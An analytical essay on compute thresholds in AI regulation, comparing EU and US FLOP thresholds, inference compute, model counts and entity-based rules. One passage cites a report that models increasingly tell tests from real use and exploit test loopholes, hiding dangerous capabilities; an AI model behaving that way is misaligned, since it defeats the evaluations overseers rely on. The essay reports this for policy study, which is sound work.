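Recent models are evidence for Hooker's criticism of the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common but uncertain estimate, most of the best models of the next two and a half years used less than three times as much. They were therefore below 10²⁶, and California's threshold would not have covered them. The European threshold would have covered most of them, at least those that used about as much compute as GPT-4.

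*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the compute that developers and users spend after training. It compares the European rule, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. In one example, a capability would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. By Forethought's exchange rate, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by using ten times the inference compute.

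The American state laws, which Ansari doesn't cover, also define frontier models by training compute. His criticism applies best to the thresholds that trigger the rules. Developers of models above the European threshold must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the models are on the market, including risks from how people use them. Developers of models below it don't have those duties, however much inference compute users buy, unless the Commission designates the model.

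Ansari also cites four ways to stay below a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra inference. The European counting rules partly close off reuse and expansion, because they count compute from reused weights, but they don't address extra inference.

Regulating inference would be harder than regulating training. A cloud company can identify the few customers who rent thousands of chips for months, but a popular model answers a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring those requests could also expose what users ask. Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. That finding assumes a cooperative company, and he judges none of the mechanisms adequate against a determined state that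 runs the models itself.

### How many models are over the line?

The available counts are somewhat old. An Epoch AI count that seems to date from mid-2025 identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. At about the same time, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported Epoch AI figures of at least 201 models above the lower European threshold and 126 more that might be above it. The first model Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

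The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Most large developers release several models, so that many companies could account for 33 models but probably not for hundreds. If hundreds of models crossed the threshold, regulators would have to assess or exempt many that are years behind the frontier.

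The compute used in the largest training runs has grown quickly. At fivefold a year, it rises from 10²⁵ FLOP to the amount used to train Grok 4 in about two and a half years. The Colossus 2 data centre, at 30% utilisation, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six hours.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

The usual reply to these problems is to revise the threshold, and the AI Act already provides for this. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission is to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises this arrangement because the Commission can act without full parliamentary approval.

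Revision of the threshold has been slow in practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision and that tens of models were expected to cross the existing threshold in the coming months. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and regular reviews. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold rise in the threshold offsets less than a year and a half of growth.

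Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If regulators want to study the most advanced models, it has to rise as training runs grow. The EU has that aim, and the Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" don't refer to a fixed level. If regulators want to catch every model that could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Barnett's proposed treaty has this second aim.

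The European threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. It covers models that are no longer remarkable, while a small new model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023 can fall below it. Changing the number cannot fix both problems, because reducing one makes the other worse.

### Tests and companies

Capability tests could fix the second problem, because they can find a dangerous model whatever its training compute. But someone has to decide which models to test, and the threshold was meant to guide that decision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also argues that tests shouldn't replace the compute threshold, since they can't cover every risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability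 could go unnoticed. Thresholds and tests can both miss dangerous models, but they are unlikely to miss the same ones, which is a reason to use them together.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. The revenue tests in California and New York are a step in this direction, though a company must still have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule that relied only on a company's size or its spending on AI research would have applied to OpenAI for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It would also cover experiments, internal use and inference without anyone having to add up FLOP.

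A company with little revenue could distil a leading model or fine-tune an open one, and an entity-based rule for large companies would miss it. Such a rule therefore works best for risks that appear first at the frontier, where the largest spenders are. For capabilities that remain dangerous after they become cheap, regulators would also need a way to find small developers, which neither revenue nor training compute provides.
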